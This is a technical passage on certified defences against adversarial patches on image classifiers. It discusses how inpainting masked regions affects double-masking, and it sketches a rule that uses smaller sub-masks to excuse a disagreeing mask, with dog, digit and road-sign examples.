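If two masks hide the head and front legs of a large dog but leave its body and tail visible, a good inpainting model would paint a head and legs that match. This should help most with a network that misinterprets black blocks, such as the ResNet that classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. But ImageNet has many classes for dog breeds, and the model may paint the head of the wrong breed. An image of an Appenzeller could then be classified as a similar breed and lose a certificate that it would have kept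 with a blank mask.

Suppose an image labeled "dog" shows a 50-pixel dog beside a large cat, and one mask hides the whole dog. The obvious way to fill the gap is with more grass, and the classifier then returns "cat", as it did with a blank mask. Inpainting may also make this error on a clean image more likely. With blank masks, a second mask over the cat's face could change the prediction to another kind of cat, and double-masking would then keep the label "dog". If the inpainting model restores a tabby's face, the prediction stays "cat" and double-masking returns it.

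The model could instead fill the masked region with a dog. The photograph might then keep the label "dog", but the same scene without a dog would also get that label when masked there, so double-masking can certify at most one of the two images. If the dog fits under a patch, the limit on all defences that must always output a label may also apply.

In the house-number example, a mask hides the bar of a white 7 and leaves a vertical stroke. If the model fills the masked region with plain background, the image looks like a clean 1. The classifier may then be more confident in this wrong answer than it was when the mask was visible, because nothing in the image shows that part of the digit is missing.

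Inpainting can therefore remove a useful clue, the block next to the off-centre stroke. The defender can restore this clue by giving the classifier the mask's position as a second input. The proof still holds because the position does not depend on the covered pixels.

The defender could also generate several fills from fixed noise and compare the labels. Labels of "7", "1" and "9" would show that the visible pixels do not determine the digit, but not which digit is right. Ignoring such masks would be unsafe, because an attacker could place the patch where the defence ignores the result.

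Context can help a model interpret a partly masked road sign. If the mask hides the first digit of 120, a model trained on signs might well fill in a 1, because the 20 is off-centre. If the mask hides the middle digit, the visible part fits 100, 110, 120 and 130, and a motorway in the background may make 120 the best guess. But a driver needs the sign most when the limit is unusual, for example at roadworks, and in those cases the guess from context is most likely to be wrong.

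### Using the covered pixels as evidence

When a mask over the dial changes the label "combination lock" to "padlock", the covered pixels explain the change. But the defender cannot safely accept every such explanation, because an attacker can plant one. Suppose the defender ignores a disagreeing mask whenever the covered pixels show an object that accounts for the majority label. An attacker puts a patch that looks like a toaster on a photograph of a dog. The classifier predicts "toaster" under most masks, which leave the patch in view, and "dog" under the mask that hides it. The defender finds something like a toaster under that mask, so it discards the only prediction free of the attacker's influence and returns "toaster".

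The masks are larger than the patch, though, and a sound rule can use this. In the standard setting, the attacker controls at most a quarter of the pixels under a mask. The defender does not know which ones, so the rule can rely on the covered pixels only if they support the same conclusion wherever the patch is.

One way to arrange this, which is a sketch and not a published defence, is to hide the masked region a piece at a time. Let $L$ be the majority label in the first round, and let $S(m)$ be a set of smaller masks that together cover every possible patch position inside the mask $m$. On a received image $\hat{x}$, the defender excuses a disagreeing mask $m$ if

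$$F(\hat{x} \odot s) = L \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } S(m).$$

If every disagreeing mask passes this test, the defence returns $L$. Otherwise, double-masking continues as usual.

This rule is safe for any image that has two-mask correctness and that the classifier also labels correctly, as $y$, under each smaller mask alone. Suppose an attack makes a wrong label $L$ the majority prediction. The classifier still predicts $y$ under the mask $m^*$ that hides the patch. One of the smaller masks inside $m^*$ also hides the whole patch, so the classifier predicts $y$ under that mask too. The defence therefore does not dismiss the disagreement under $m^*$, and double-masking then recovers $y$.

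On the clean photograph of the small dog and the large cat, the rule corrects the error. When the mask covers the dog, the classifier returns "cat", which differs from the majority prediction. The defender then divides the mask's area among 81 smaller masks, each 35 pixels wide, so that at least one of them covers any given 32-pixel patch inside it. Each smaller mask leaves at least 51% of the dog visible, so by the earlier assumption the classifier returns "dog" every time. The defence therefore disregards the "cat" prediction and returns "dog" after 117 predictions, which take the vision transformer about two seconds. Using masks of that size over the whole picture would take 2,401 predictions in the first round alone.

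If the dog were only 30 pixels wide, one of the smaller masks could hide all of it and the label would change to "cat". The defence would then not excuse the larger mask, which is correct because an attacker could have painted over the whole dog. Whether the defence excuses the mask over the combination lock also depends on whether the dial is bigger than a patch. The 7 is a borderline case. The larger mask hides 8 columns of its bar, a patch-sized hole would leave 3 of those visible, and the classifier may or may not recognise a 7 from them.

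The rule does not certify the dog-and-cat photograph. A patch on the dog can still make all 36 labels "cat", as it can against a defence with alarms. Because the labels then all agree, the defence returns "cat" without testing the smaller masks.
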